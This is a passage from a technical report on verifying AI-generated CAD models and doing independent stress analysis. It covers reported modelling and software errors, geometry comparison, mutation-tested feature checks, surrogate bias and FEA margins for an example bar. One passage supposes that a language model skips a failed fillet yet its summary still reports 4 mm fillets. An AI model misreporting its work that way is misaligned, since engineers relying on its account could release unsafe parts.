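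CROSS's *Further example of incorrect finite element modelling* describes another such error, in a model of an entire building where masonry walls were fully attached to the concrete slabs. This time an engineer found the problem while checking the model. The engineer then tried several software packages and found that disconnecting the walls properly was possible but fiddly. Some programs released the edge of a wall but left its corners attached, so the wall could still stiffen the slab after a user had switched the connection off.

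A support that exists only in the model can be just as misleading. In *Safety Report Examples*, Livesey describes a design for a brick retaining wall 1.8 m high with movement joints every 4.5 m. The computer model treated the wall panel as fully fixed on three sides. But movement joints let neighbouring panels move separately, so they can't hold the ends of a panel rigid. The base would have had to resist nearly all the overturning.

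### Wrong numbers behind the right name

In the cases above, the engineers described the structure wrongly, but the program's own data can also be wrong. CROSS's *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (April 2026) describes how a reporter found a steel section with erroneous data in a program's database. Engineers select a standard beam from such a database by name, and the program looks up the properties it needs.

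One of these properties is the section modulus, which converts a bending moment into a stress:

stress = bending moment / section modulus

A beam with a section modulus of 500 cm³ carrying a moment of 100 kN·m has a bending stress of 200 MPa. If the database mistakenly lists 600 cm³, the program calculates 167 MPa. The drawing still shows the right beam with the right outline, and the workshop supplies that beam. Running the analysis again in the same program would repeat the error, which is why CROSS emphasizes varied forms of quality assurance. Comparing the database value with the steelmaker's printed table would reveal the error.

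The case concerns a conventional database, and CROSS attributes nothing in it to AI. Other programs have had such faults too. Bentley's *STAAD.Pro 22.01.00.39* lists critical and high-severity defects in one build of the company's structural analysis program, including an error in the deflection check for all design codes and another in computing a section modulus. The deflection error was present in build 20.07.00.01, and Bentley fixed it in build 22.03.00.28.

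Publishing a list of software defects helps only the users who read it and update their software. CROSS's *Risks associated with using outdated design software* (October 2025) raised the concern that engineers were still using old programs that might give incorrect and potentially unsafe results.

### The photocopier that changed the dimensions

A plan can also change after the design is finished, when it is copied. In July 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel learned that a Xerox WorkCentre copier had changed numbers on a construction plan. Each room on the plan had a box stating its floor area. According to Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, someone noticed the error because the copy gave one room about 22 m² and the much larger room next to it 14 m².

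Cluley reports in *Amazing Xerox scanner flaw can mangle numbers in your documents* that a Xerox scanner put 14.13 m² in two boxes where the original areas were 21.11 m² and 17.42 m².

The cause was a method of compressing scanned pages. The software cuts the page into small patches, groups the patches that look alike, and stores one patch from each group to use in place of the others. If it wrongly groups a small 6 with an 8, it prints a sharp 8 in place of the 6. A lossless version of the method also stores the difference between each original patch and its substitute, so the software can restore the correct digit. Kriesel concluded that Xerox's machines lacked this correction.

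The wrong digits were as crisp as the right ones and sat neatly in their boxes, without the blurred or broken characters most people expect in a bad scan. Character recognition was switched off, so users had no reason to think that the machine was interpreting the text. One scanner model made the same substitutions each time, while another produced different wrong numbers on each run. In both of Kriesel's real-world examples, including a table of ascending costs in which a 65 had become an 85, a reader caught the error because the numbers broke a pattern.

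Xerox took almost three weeks to establish the extent of the problem. Kriesel reported it on 25 July, and the support staff he contacted had never heard of it. On 6 August, a Xerox vice-president told him the company knew that characters could change at the "normal" compression setting, and that the manual said so. The company recommended the factory default, "higher", and said the problem did not occur there, but Kriesel then reproduced it at that setting. By 12 August, Xerox had confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could affect all compression modes, and it released the first patches on 22 August.

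According to Kriesel, the bug affected hundreds of thousands of machines, and nobody could say how many received the patch because Xerox had no central list of customers. He warned that altered plans for something like a bridge could endanger lives, but he reported no such accident. The software matched patterns by fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

### What the CROSS review counted

It would help a reviewer to know how common such flaws are. The nearest thing to a count comes from the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), a professional body based in the UK, which reviewed more than 900 CROSS reports. Lockhart (2026), in *Digital reflections*, gives the results:

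| Type of problem | Share of all reports |
|---|---|
| Calculation errors | 22% |
| Errors in modelling, including building information modelling (BIM) | 13% |
| Incorrect use of monitoring methods | 8% |
| Reports involving digital processes, in total | 43% |

The three categories add up to the total, so the review apparently treats every calculation error as digital. Lockhart says these errors often came from inconsistent calculations and assumptions, which can occur in a spreadsheet, a script or a notebook. The 43% therefore includes many ordinary human mistakes made while using a computer.

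The percentages cover only the reports that engineers chose to send, which include both collapses and errors that a checker caught on paper. The 43% figure is therefore not the share of structural failures with a digital cause, or the share of digital designs that contain an error. It could also rise just because engineers do more of their work on computers, even if the software became safer. None of the published categories separates AI from other software, so the review can't show whether AI tools have contributed to any of the reported problems.

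Even with these limits, the review supports the conclusion that errors in calculations and models were common among the problems engineers thought worth reporting, well before language models could have produced many of the designs. Companies are therefore adding AI tools to design processes that already let some errors through.

### What is known about failures involving AI

The December 2026 search found warnings and opinions about AI in design, but no confirmed accident involving generative design, a learned shape generator or a language model that writes CAD code. The search was too limited to rule out a case in a court file, an insurer's records or a regulator's archive.

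In *Why Text-to-Geometry AI Keeps Failing on Simple Parts*, an article typical of the commentary, Farid (August 2026) argues that models trained on words and images instead of physics miss the design intent in something as simple as a lock washer. Farid writes for Leo AI, which sells its own engineering software. The "failing" in the title refers to generated designs, not parts that broke in use.

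Professional bodies are preparing for the problem but have not published a case. IStructE's *Technology and digital* collects guidance on using language models for calculations, along with a summary of a June 2025 roundtable on the safety risks of AI. It lists no failures caused by AI, though a guidance page would not necessarily list them.

Two cases that come up in this discussion are not recorded examples of hidden flaws in automated design. The 2018 collapse of a pedestrian bridge in Florida followed conventional design errors, and an ethics case from the US National Society of Professional Engineers about AI-assisted work is guidance on professional conduct, not an accident investigation.

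The absence of a known accident would be reassuring if such accidents reliably became public. There are several reasons to doubt that they do:

- Reporting is often voluntary. CROSS has published more than 1,000 safety reports in 20 years, but it depends on someone recognising an error and deciding to write in. It also removes details that could identify the project.
- Companies avoid publicity. Kriesel says that businesses affected by the Xerox bug contacted him, some of them with safety- or security-critical documents, and that they typically did not want the matter known. Some did not even want their own employees to hear of it.
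- An investigator may be unable to tell which tool made the shape, because a STEP export usually drops the design history and a reviewer may have edited the part since. In *The Hidden Cost of Lost Engineering Intent* (2026), Andre Wegner of Authentise and Thomas Rees of ToffeeX argue that engineering organisations preserve their models and simulations much better than the reasons behind them. Both companies sell engineering software, but the point is plausible.
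- An engineer who finds a closed bolt hole before release will usually just reopen it. That is a success for the review, but it leaves no public record of how often the tool makes the mistake.

Another reason is that fatigue failures take time to appear. At 50 load cycles a day, the example bar with 1 mm fillets would take nearly six years to reach its shortened life of about 104,000 cycles. Text-to-CAD tools that produce usable parts are newer than that, so any fatigue failures from their early output may not have happened yet.

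The absence of failures publicly traced to AI design tools proves little. If each failure caused by such a tool had a one-in-20 chance of being publicly traced to it, the chance that none of 20 failures had been traced would be 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and nobody has the data to replace it with a real one. Even a complete list of accidents would not give a failure rate without a count of the safety-critical parts that these tools have helped design.

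## Comparing the delivered model with the requirement

Because no failure rate is known, an engineer has to check each model individually, starting with its geometry. The check begins with quick tests of the whole part, such as its units and volume, and ends with slower measurements of single features. The quick tests find gross errors, but a bar whose fillets have shrunk from 4 mm to 1 mm can easily pass them.

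### Fixing the reference

The engineer first decides what to compare the model with. For a new part, the reference is the requirement list, with a number, a tolerance and a source for each item. For a changed part, it is the last approved CAD model plus the list of requested changes. The approved file should be stored where the AI tool can't overwrite it.

Neither an AI tool's summary of its own work nor a copy of the model simplified for analysis can serve as the reference. If a language model writes a script that skips a failed fillet and carries on, its summary may still list 4 mm fillets on the bar. Defeaturing tools such as the one described in ITI's *CADfix CAD Model Simplification and Defeaturing for CAE* remove holes, fillets and chamfers on purpose, so a delivered model that had lost the same features would match the simplified copy.

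Simple parts allow a reference that owes nothing to any CAD program. Each fillet on the example bar adds (1 − π/4) × r² × thickness, so the volume should be:

60,000 + 40,000 + 2 × (1 − π/4) × 4² × 10 = 100,069 mm³

### Units, material and a closed solid

The bar should fit exactly into a box of 200 × 60 × 10 mm. If a program reads inches as millimetres, the box measures 7.9 × 2.4 × 0.4 mm and the volume is too small by a factor of 25.4³, or about 16,400.

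If the engineer compares masses, the result depends on the material as well as the shape. The aluminium bar weighs 270 g at a density of 2,700 kg/m³, but would weigh about 786 g in steel. If one program lists aluminium at 2,700 kg/m³ and another at 2,710, their masses for the same shape will differ by 0.37%, nearly six times the effect of shrinking both fillets. Comparing volumes avoids this problem.

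The engineer then tests that the solid is closed and valid, because the later numbers depend on it. *Mesh Metrics*, a software tutorial, warns that a computed volume is meaningful only for a closed mesh. For a shape with flat faces, a program can find the volume by adding up a contribution from each face:

volume = ⅓ × sum of (face area × distance from the origin to the plane of the face)

The distance counts as negative if the face points towards the origin. If the bar's top face is missing and the origin is on the bottom face, the program reports about 66,700 mm³. Moving the origin into the plane of the missing face makes the program report the correct volume even though the model is broken, because that face would have contributed nothing to the total.

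The number of separate solids is also worth checking. A single part should have one, and a higher number means that generative design has left a mounting pad detached from the rest. *Part CheckGeometry* describes a tool in the free CAD program FreeCAD that reports geometry errors along with the number of faces and solids, area, volume, centre of mass and moments of inertia.

### Volume, area, centre of gravity and inertia

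The table compares the required bar with a version that has 1 mm fillets. The moment of inertia measures how far the mass lies from an axis, here the bar's long central axis.

| Property | Required, 4 mm fillets | Delivered, 1 mm fillets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size | 200 × 60 × 10 mm | 200 × 60 × 10 mm | none |
| Number of faces | 12 | 12 | none |
| Volume | 100,069 mm³ | 100,004 mm³ | −0.06% |
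| Surface area | 25,179 mm² | 25,192 mm² | +0.05% |
| Centre of gravity, from wide end | 90.007 mm | 90.000 mm | −0.007 mm |
| Moment of inertia | 65,333 g·mm² | 65,255 g·mm² | −0.12% |
| Fillet radius | 4 mm | 1 mm | −75% |

The smaller fillets remove about 64 mm³, which is within a 0.1% volume tolerance. The change would exceed a 0.1% tolerance on the moment of inertia, because the fillets lie relatively far from the axis. But 3 mm fillets would change the moment of inertia by only 0.06%, which is within that tolerance.

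A tighter tolerance helps when two exact B-reps should be identical, since their volumes should then agree far more closely than 0.1%. But no tolerance can catch every difference. *On validating STEP product data exchange* (Kuzminykh and Hoffmann, 2007) proves that different solids can have exactly the same volume, surface area, centre of gravity and moments of inertia about every axis through that centre. In one pair, one solid has three holes through it and the other has none.

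The proof relies on the fact that moving material to the directly opposite side of the centre leaves the moments unchanged. For the same reason, these properties can't be used to tell a left-handed screw from a right-handed one. A similar problem can occur in real parts, such as a round flange with a keyway and three equally spaced bolt holes. Turning the ring of holes by 20° changes none of these properties, but the flange no longer bolts on with its keyway in the right place.

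### Mapping the surface deviation

A deviation map shows where two shapes differ. Software places both models in the same coordinate system and measures point-by-point distances as for the Chamfer distance, but colours them on the surface instead of averaging them. Measured from the delivered surface, the bar with 1 mm fillets deviates by up to 1.24 mm, in the middle of each fillet. That should stand out, but several settings can hide it or a similar error:

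- **Percentages of points.** The affected area is about 0.6% of the surface, so a report that 99% of points lie within 0.1 mm would be true.
- **A loose limit.** A 3 mm fillet deviates by at most 0.41 mm and would pass McClelland's 0.5 mm tolerance for free-form surfaces.
- **Measuring in one direction.** Suppose the delivered model lacks a rib 1 mm thick and 10 mm high. Distances from the delivered surface to the reference reach only 0.5 mm at that spot, while distances from the reference to the delivered surface reach 10 mm.
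- **Automatic alignment.** If the software first shifts the delivered model to get the best fit, it can remove a genuine position error.

### Measuring each critical feature

The last step is to measure every feature that the part's strength or fit depends on. Software can read the diameter and position of a hole or the radius of a fillet directly from a B-rep. The engineer also checks that the number of holes is correct, that through holes are open at both ends, and that each fillet is on the right edge.

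Checking wall thickness takes more work. A program can measure straight through the material from many points on the surface to the opposite side and report the smallest distance. To check clearance, the engineer models the required empty space as a solid and calculates its overlap with the part, which should be zero. For a bolt, that solid would be the clearance cylinder that McClelland specifies.

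The shrunken fillet differs from the requirement by 75% in this measurement but only 0.06% in volume. It would cut the bar's fatigue life to about a tenth, so skipping the step could be dangerous.

General limits are a useful supplement to the list of critical features, but they don't replace it. In the larger, 300-part version of their benchmark, published in August 2026, Singh and Dubey require walls of at least 1 mm, holes of at least 2 mm, and holes no deeper than eight times their diameter. The bar with 1 mm fillets would satisfy all of these limits. Singh and Dubey also checked dimensions and features specific to each part. Eight language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced 1,030 valid solids in 2,400 attempts, and 58% of those solids broke at least one stated requirement.

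*GOPR-CAD* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for Text2CAD, the model trained specifically for CAD. Text2CAD produced a STEP file for 94% of 300 standard mechanical parts but passed only 37% of the structural checks, which covered features such as bores, shared axes and bolt holes.

### Stored check values in aerospace

The aerospace industry has a standard way to check whether a model has changed in storage or translation. The LOTAR (Long Term Archiving and Retrieval) standards, numbered EN 9300 in Europe, cover the archiving of digital product data, and Part 110 covers 3D geometry. According to iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*, Part 110 includes verification rules for consistency and data quality, and validation rules that archivists store with the geometry to check its essential characteristics. DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists a draft revision dated February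 2026.

The stored values are called validation properties. CAx-IF's *Recommended Practices for Geometric and Assembly Validation Properties* (2023), from a forum that tests data exchange between CAD systems, describes how to use them:

1. The sender's CAD program calculates properties such as volume, surface area and centre of gravity, and writes them into the STEP file with the shape.
2. The receiver's program translates the shape and calculates the same properties again.
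3. The receiver compares the two sets and accepts the exchange if they agree within a set tolerance.

In its own tests, CAx-IF counts a deviation of less than 1% in volume or area as a success. It gives 0.5% as an example of a well-proven industrial limit. The bar with 1 mm fillets would pass even at the stricter limit. If the translation loses a 6 mm bolt hole from the bar, the volume changes by 0.28%, which passes, and the surface area changes by 0.52%, which only just fails. A missing 5 mm hole would pass both tests.

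A finer check, which CAx-IF says is required for LOTAR, uses a cloud of points. The sender stores sample points from every face, and the receiver measures how far each point lies from the translated surface. CAx-IF recommends a minimum number of points per face because tiny faces are the most likely to change. If a 4 mm fillet had shrunk to 1 mm, points in the middle of the original fillet would be 1.17 mm off. This is slightly less than the 1.24 mm on the deviation map because the distance is measured from the original surface. But the points come only from the original surface, so the check could miss a small unwanted lump between them.

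The recalculation is more convincing if different software does it. CoreTechnologie's *VDA and SASIG quality check*, a vendor's page, describes a tool that reads the values the original CAD program wrote and checks them with the vendor's own geometry software.

These values reveal only changes made after the sender calculates them. If an AI tool shrinks the fillets before export, the CAD program calculates the properties from the 1 mm version, and later comparisons show no difference. To check AI output, the engineer has to use values from the approved model or from a hand calculation. iTeh Standards' *EN 9300-110* (2018) also leaves out parametric geometry and tolerances, so the engineer has to check those separately.

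### Tests tried on deliberately altered copies

Engineers can write feature measurements as small programs and run them on every new version. Mallis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTESTS*, did this for 200 parts. Each CADTest is a few lines of Python that measure a finished B-rep and return pass or fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tests from each part's description, without access to the reference model.

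A test can pass because it is too weak to detect errors. Software developers check for this with mutation testing, in which they deliberately add faults to a program and see whether their tests fail. Mallis and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to make altered copies of each part, for example with a hole removed or a dimension changed. The tests had to pass on the reference model, even when it was rotated or moved, and at least one test had to fail on each altered copy. Claude then used the results to revise the tests in up to four rounds.

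The revised tests caught over 90% of the altered copies used in the revision. On a separate set, the revision raised the share caught from 64% to 79% for detailed descriptions and from 55% to 73% for vague ones. The real catch rates could be lower, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 made both sets and may have left out the same kinds of error each time.

The test scores still matched human judgments better than the Chamfer distance, the usual shape score. Five annotators judged 125 generated models, and the majority accepted 98 of them. The test score would rank an accepted model above a rejected one about 85% of the time, compared with 67% for the Chamfer distance. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so no test could match all of them.

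A detection rate depends on how subtle the alterations are. Pang and colleagues tested their checks on 86 altered models and caught all of them, but the alterations were crude. To test the check for mounting holes, for example, they replaced the part with a plate that had no holes.

The example bar shows how mutation testing improves a check. The table compares three versions of a fillet test on five altered bars. The strictest version requires exactly two cylindrical faces with a radius of 4.0 ± 0.1 mm. Their axes must run through the thickness, 104 mm from the wide end and 24 mm either side of the centreline.

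| Altered bar | At least two cylindrical faces | Exactly two, 4 mm radius | Exactly two, 4 mm radius, right position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fillets | caught | caught | caught |
| 1 mm fillets | missed | caught | caught |
| All eight edges rounded to 4 mm | missed | caught | caught |
| Two end corners rounded to 4 mm instead of the step | missed | missed | caught |
| Correct fillets, but bar 9 mm thick | missed | missed | missed |

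The detection rate rises from 20% to 60% and then 80%. The 9 mm bar needs a separate thickness test. An engineer should also run the tests on a good bar in the file format the supplier will deliver, because a correct part would fail if conversion turned its fillets into free-form surfaces.

The published CADTests are less suited to small safety-critical features. Only 6.5% of the parts use operations such as fillets, shells and sweeps. Mallis and colleagues also told Claude to set tolerances relative to the size of the part. A tolerance of 1% of the bar's length would be 2 mm, which would let a 2.5 mm fillet pass as a 4 mm one. Mallis and colleagues discarded altered copies that were too similar to the reference. A bar with 1 mm fillets overlaps the correct one by 99.94%, so their filter might have removed it.

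### Checking every edit

An AI edit can damage features unrelated to the request, so the checks have to run again after every edit. Singh and Dubey counted an edit as successful only if it made the requested change and preserved a set of protected properties. The eight language models succeeded in 59% to 72% of cases. For parts from one source, they also grouped the results by how the original shape had been built. The models succeeded on 247 of 248 edits to shapes built by adding a single independent body, but on only 40% to 46% of edits to shapes built with joins, several bodies, or the cuts found in most real brackets.

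Resizing can also introduce errors long after the model first passes. In one of Singh and Dubey's examples, a program linked a flange's radius to its bolt circle and to the base of a cone. At the smallest radius, the calculated stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa in the reference design. If a part will come in several sizes, the engineer should run the feature tests on each size.

Comparison requires a saved copy of every version. *Controllable CAD Generation and Interactive Editing of Fluid Rotors* (2026) describes a design agent that saves a new CAD model and a new set of parameters each time it generates a shape. The engineer should compare each version with both the previous version and the last approved model. If ten edits each shrink a 4 mm fillet by 0.1 mm, every step may be within tolerance, but the fillet ends up at 3 mm. Researchers know little about how language models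 perform over long series of edits, and *LLM4CAD-Editor* (2026) lists the question as future work.

Predicting how much an edit should change the volume makes the volume check much more sensitive. If the engineer asks for a 6 mm hole through the bar, the volume should fall by 283 mm³. If the tool also shrinks the fillets to 1 mm, the volume falls by 347 mm³. The unexplained 64 mm³ is 0.06% of the bar's volume but 23% of the expected change.

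Engineers can also lock critical features so that the AI tool can't change them. They can keep the critical dimensions in a file the tool can read but not write. Or they can let the tool shape only the body of the part, then cut the holes and add the fillets with a script an engineer has reviewed. They still need to measure a locked feature afterwards, because an edit to the body can leave no room for it.

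### Wrong requirements and shapes without a reference

All these checks assume that the reference is right. If somebody typed 1 mm instead of 4 mm for the fillet radius in the requirement list, a bar with 1 mm fillets passes every test. The source noted beside each requirement lets a second engineer check the radius against the calculation or standard it came from. An approved model used as the reference can also be wrong, and a new version with the same mistake will pass the comparison.

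A shape from generative design usually has no earlier model to compare it with. The engineer can still check that the part contains every Preserve in full, stays out of every Obstacle, forms a single solid and meets the limits on mass and wall thickness. The engineer can't judge the rest of the shape by comparison, because a strut 3 mm thick might be ample or dangerously thin, depending on the load it carries.

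## Doing an independent stress analysis

Measuring a strut can show that it is 3 mm thick, but a stress analysis is needed to show whether 3 mm is enough. Generative software has usually run one already and often supplies a plot of low stresses with the model. That plot is weak evidence for accepting the part because the analysis used the same loads and supports as the design, and the software kept this shape for doing well in that analysis.

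### One wrong input can pass twice

Fusion copies the loads, supports and materials from the generative study into the stress analysis. If the designer types 23 kN instead of 32 kN, the software designs a part for 23 kN, the analysis tests it at 23 kN, and both report success. For the example bar, the analysis would give a peak stress of 129 MPa at the 4 mm fillets instead of 179 MPa, and a finer mesh would only bring the result closer to 129 MPa.

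McClelland, who wants fewer handovers, sees the shared inputs as an advantage. In NASA's podcast *Small Steps, Giant Leaps* (2022), he compares the usual chain of designer, stress analyst and machinist, often in different organisations, to a game of telephone. If one tool does the design, the FEA and the fabrication check together, the three cannot become inconsistent with each other.

He is right about that kind of error, but a stress analyst who has to re-enter the load also has to look it up, which is a good chance to notice the 23. A team can get both benefits by letting the tool iterate on its own inputs and then re-entering them from the requirement before release.

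### Optimisers favour shapes that the model flatters

An optimiser ranks shapes by a calculated score, and every score contains some error, even when the inputs are correct. A shape can therefore rank first because it is good or because the calculation overestimates how good it is.

The best-known example in topology optimisation is the checkerboard, which *HoneyTop90* (2022) describes as patches of alternating solid and empty elements. On a square grid, the solid elements touch only at their corners. A real part built like that would have almost no strength, because its joints would have no width. In the calculation, however, elements that touch at a corner share a node there, and force passes through it. *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) attributes the pattern to the artificial stiffness of low-order elements, the simplest kind.

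Pimanov and Oseledets (2017), in *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator*, show why an optimiser drifts towards such patterns. A common score is compliance, the load multiplied by the displacement it causes, which is low for a stiff part. For this score:

true compliance = calculated compliance + (error in the energy norm)²

Because a square is never negative, the calculation can make the part look too stiff but never too flexible. An optimiser can therefore lower the calculated compliance either by stiffening the part or by increasing the error. If one shape has a true compliance of 10 and a calculated value of 9.5, and another has a true compliance of 12 and a calculated value of 9, the optimiser returns the second shape, even though it is less stiff.

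Pimanov and Oseledets tested this on a heat-conduction problem, which follows the same mathematics. In their test, a lower score means a cooler plate. They took a checkerboard that had scored well and recalculated the same shape on finer meshes. As the number of elements rose from 8,192 to about 2.1 million, the score worsened by 32%, from 0.076 to 0.100, and it was still rising.

Software makers have had remedies for checkerboards for decades. The traditional remedies are filters, which blend the values of neighbouring elements, according to *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021). *HoneyTop90* uses hexagonal elements, which always share a whole edge with their neighbours. A current commercial program should therefore rarely return a checkerboard. But these remedies target only that pattern, and the equation applies to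 every shape the software compares.

Surrogate models have a similar problem, which selection alone can cause. Suppose a surrogate is unbiased, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5%. A team screens 100 shapes that all have a true peak stress of 179 MPa and keeps the one with the lowest prediction. On average, that prediction will be about 12.5% too low, at 157 MPa.

Yeh (2026), in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, found a large error of this sort in the design of a power module, an electronic switch built on layers of copper and ceramic. He trained surrogates on 48 finite element simulations, used several optimisers to search for better layer thicknesses and materials, and then simulated 13 of the proposed designs. The surrogates predicted warping to within 1.1%. For the designs chosen for the lowest ceramic stress, however, they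 predicted about 9.6 MPa, 26% below the roughly 13 MPa found in the new simulations. The best design in the original simulations had a stress of 10.6 MPa, lower than any of the proposed designs.

Most of the proposed designs had at least one layer within 1% of its permitted limit, where there were few training examples. Yeh added the new simulations to the training data and retrained twice, which cut the error for the lowest-stress designs to about 10%.

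The 26% should not be taken as typical. The stress surrogate had explained only about 31% of the variation across 12 test designs, compared with 99% for warping, so there was already reason to distrust it. The stress measure also shifted by up to 16% when Yeh refined the mesh.

*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) ran several optimisers on a surrogate for car drag. All of them produced cars with visibly unrealistic, drooping rears, for which the surrogate predicted very low drag. For wing sections, the surrogate's drag error can be as low as 0.37% in ordinary flow, but its lift-to-drag ratio for the best design was off by about 9%. *HFORD* (2026), on the design of microchip components, calls this an "optimization illusion" and notes that it occurs even when a surrogate does well on held-out test data.

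A full simulation can also confirm an optimised design. In *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026), the surrogate's predicted drag for an optimised saloon car was within 2.3% of the value from a full flow simulation, which confirmed a 7.4% reduction. The researchers had first simulated 150 shapes close to the starting design and used most of them to adapt the surrogate. They still needed the final simulation to know that the optimum was sound.

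### Loads from the requirement, then an estimate by hand

An independent analysis starts from the requirement list, and the analyst traces each load to its source. For the example bar, the analyst finds the document or person that the 32 kN figure came from.

The load is often itself calculated. For early spacecraft designs, McClelland uses a table that gives a launch acceleration for each mass. In his example, a structure carries components of 5 kg and 10 kg. He adds 20% for the structure, for a total of 18 kg, and the table gives an acceleration of about 32 times gravity, which means a force of about 5.7 kN. If the heavier component later grows to 14 kg, the same method gives about 6.7 kN, but a design study set up before the change still contains the old load.

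A load copied from an older project may need to be derived again because the standard behind it may have changed. Vibrationdata's *NASA-STD-5002B* reports that on 10 March 2026 NASA replaced its standard for load analyses of spacecraft and payloads.

The same applies to material strength. McClelland tells engineers to check Fusion's material properties against MMPDS, a handbook of metal properties, and to take the allowable stress for the exact alloy, heat treatment and specification that the workshop will use.

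The analyst then estimates the answer by hand and writes it down before looking at any computed result, because someone who has seen the result can easily find a reason to adjust the estimate. For the bar, the published equation gives a peak stress of 179 MPa at the fillets. The chart's Kt is 7% lower, which gives 167 MPa. The bar should also stretch by about 0.19 mm.

The stretch is worth estimating because a reviewer can't detect the wrong material from stress alone. A steel bar of the same shape under the same pull has the same elastic stresses but stretches only about a third as far.

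No chart covers a generated bracket with curved, branching struts. The analyst can still imagine cutting the bracket at a few places, work out the force and bending moment that must cross each cut to balance the loads, and calculate the stress from the measured cross-sections. This gives the average stress and the bending stress in the main struts but not the local peaks, so the results will agree less closely with FEA.

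### Analysing the shape that the workshop will make

The analysis has to use the released geometry, with every edit included. McClelland says FEA should follow any CAD edit, even one that looks harmless. For example, he recommends adding spare threaded holes to a finished design for wiring or thermal blankets, but says engineers should repeat the analysis if the holes carry significant load.

An empty hole, which carries no load, can matter just as much if it sits in a highly stressed place. Suppose someone drills a 2.26 mm hole, the size for a #4 screw thread, through the middle of the bar's narrow half. The formula for a central hole gives a Kt of 2.83. The average stress beside the hole is 85 MPa and the peak is 240 MPa, a third more than at the fillets.

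The analyst should import the released STEP file and remeasure the critical features in the analysis program, since import and repair can change them. The analyst can leave out small features far from any critical stress, but must keep the fillets at the step.

The analysis should also use the dimensions of the worst part that inspection would accept. An International Space Station rule quoted by NASA requires analysts to use the minimum thickness on the drawing for pressure vessels, structures that could buckle, and structures with a single load path. The example bar has a single load path. If its thickness may vary by 0.5 mm, the thinnest acceptable bar is 9.5 mm thick and its stresses are 5% higher. The rule also permits analysts to use measured dimensions once they are available.

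### Reactions, mesh refinement and false peaks

After the first run, the analyst adds up the reactions, the forces the supports exert on the part. For the bar, they should total 32 kN along its length and zero sideways. Suppose an earlier analyst entered the load as a pressure of 80 MPa on the narrow end. That gives 32 kN on an end 40 mm wide, but if the designer widens it to 45 mm, the same pressure gives 36 kN, and the analyst will see the change at once in the total.

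The reactions also reveal a missing load. If reconstruction has removed a loaded surface and the engineer forgets to attach the load elsewhere, the total reaction is too low. However, balanced reactions don't show that the stresses are accurate, and the error in the Sleipner A analysis was in the stresses.

The accuracy of the calculated stresses depends on the mesh. The voxel model used for optimisation is too coarse to capture local stress peaks and leaves out the stresses at element corners, which is one reason McClelland suggests a safety factor of 2 to 3 in the generative study.

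For the detailed analysis, he recommends Fusion's automatic refinement, which shrinks the elements until the result changes by less than 10% on the medium setting or 5% on the high one. It works on one load case at a time, usually the one with the lowest margin. A different load may put the peak stress where the mesh is still coarse, so the analyst should repeat the refinement for any load case with a similar margin.

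The error left after the last mesh refinement depends on how quickly refinement reduces it, so a 5% change between the last two meshes doesn't guarantee that the result is within 5% of the true value. The remaining error is as large as the last change if each refinement halves the error, and a third of that change if each refinement cuts the error to a quarter. The analyst can see which case is closer by comparing three or more meshes.

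McClelland also advises switching off curved elements, which sometimes make meshing fail. Straight-sided elements turn a fillet into flat facets, so the mesh should have several elements around the curve. On the bar's 4 mm fillets, 1 mm elements give about six around the curve.

Some peaks never settle because the model itself creates them. These usually occur at sharp inner corners and supports. Programs often treat a bolted surface as perfectly rigid, which no real joint is, so the calculated stress at its edge can be far too high. In one of McClelland's examples, the stress was 232.5 MPa at the support and 83 MPa one element away. He considers it generally acceptable to use the lower figure.

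The choice of where to read the stress can decide whether the part passes. With a yield allowable of 241 MPa and a factor of 1.25, a reading of 232.5 MPa gives a margin of −0.17, while 83 MPa gives +1.32. The rule also depends on the mesh, because smaller elements put the reading closer to the false peak. It is safer to fix the distance in millimetres in advance. If the margin is still thin, the analyst models the bolt and the contact surfaces in detail.

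Averaging the stress over a small region is another common remedy, and it needs its own convergence check. Yeh averaged the ceramic stress over a 0.1 mm deep layer because the peaks lay at sharp corners. In one design, reducing the depth to 0.09 mm raised the result from 16.9 to 20.9 MPa, because a whole row of calculation points dropped out of the average.

Very thin sliver surfaces, often left by reconstruction, can also produce unrealistic stresses. McClelland's remedy is to edit the shape. The edited model is a new version, so it needs the geometry checks again.

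### The example bar's margins

NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) gives general safety factors for metal parts of 1.25 on yield and 1.4 on breaking. NASA describes the standard's criteria as minimums unless a risk assessment justifies lower values. The table compares the two estimates of Kt for the bar, using an assumed yield allowable of 241 MPa.

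| Fillet radius | Peak stress, published equation | Yield margin | Peak stress, Kt 7% lower | Yield margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 179 MPa | +0.08 | 167 MPa | +0.15 |
| 3 mm | 196 MPa | −0.02 | 183 MPa | +0.05 |
| 2 mm | 223 MPa | −0.14 | 208 MPa | −0.07 |
| 1 mm | 281 MPa | −0.31 | 262 MPa | −0.26 |

The bar passes with 4 mm fillets and fails with 1 mm fillets, whichever estimate the analyst uses. With 3 mm fillets, the estimates disagree, and only a well-refined FEA can settle whether the bar passes. Breaking is less critical here. For an assumed breaking strength of 290 MPa, the published equation gives margins of +0.16 with 4 mm fillets and −0.26 with 1 mm fillets.

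A negative margin in this table means that metal at the fillet would exceed the permitted stress, not that the bar would break. Under a single steady load, the rule for ductile metals allows the analyst to use the average stress of 80 MPa, which gives a margin of +1.41 with either fillet. The project team should decide which stress to use before anyone sees the results, because they will be tempted to switch rules if the part fails. If the load repeats, neither margin is enough, and the part needs a separate fatigue calculation.

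The margin of +0.08 is thin enough that if the FEA result could still be 10% too low, the true peak might be 197 MPa and the margin −0.02. With a 5% error, the margin would still be +0.03, so this bar needs the stricter refinement setting. The European space standards body ECSS (2019) defines a separate "model factor" to allow for how well a mathematical model represents the structure. An illustrative model factor of 1.1 would also make the bar's margin negative.

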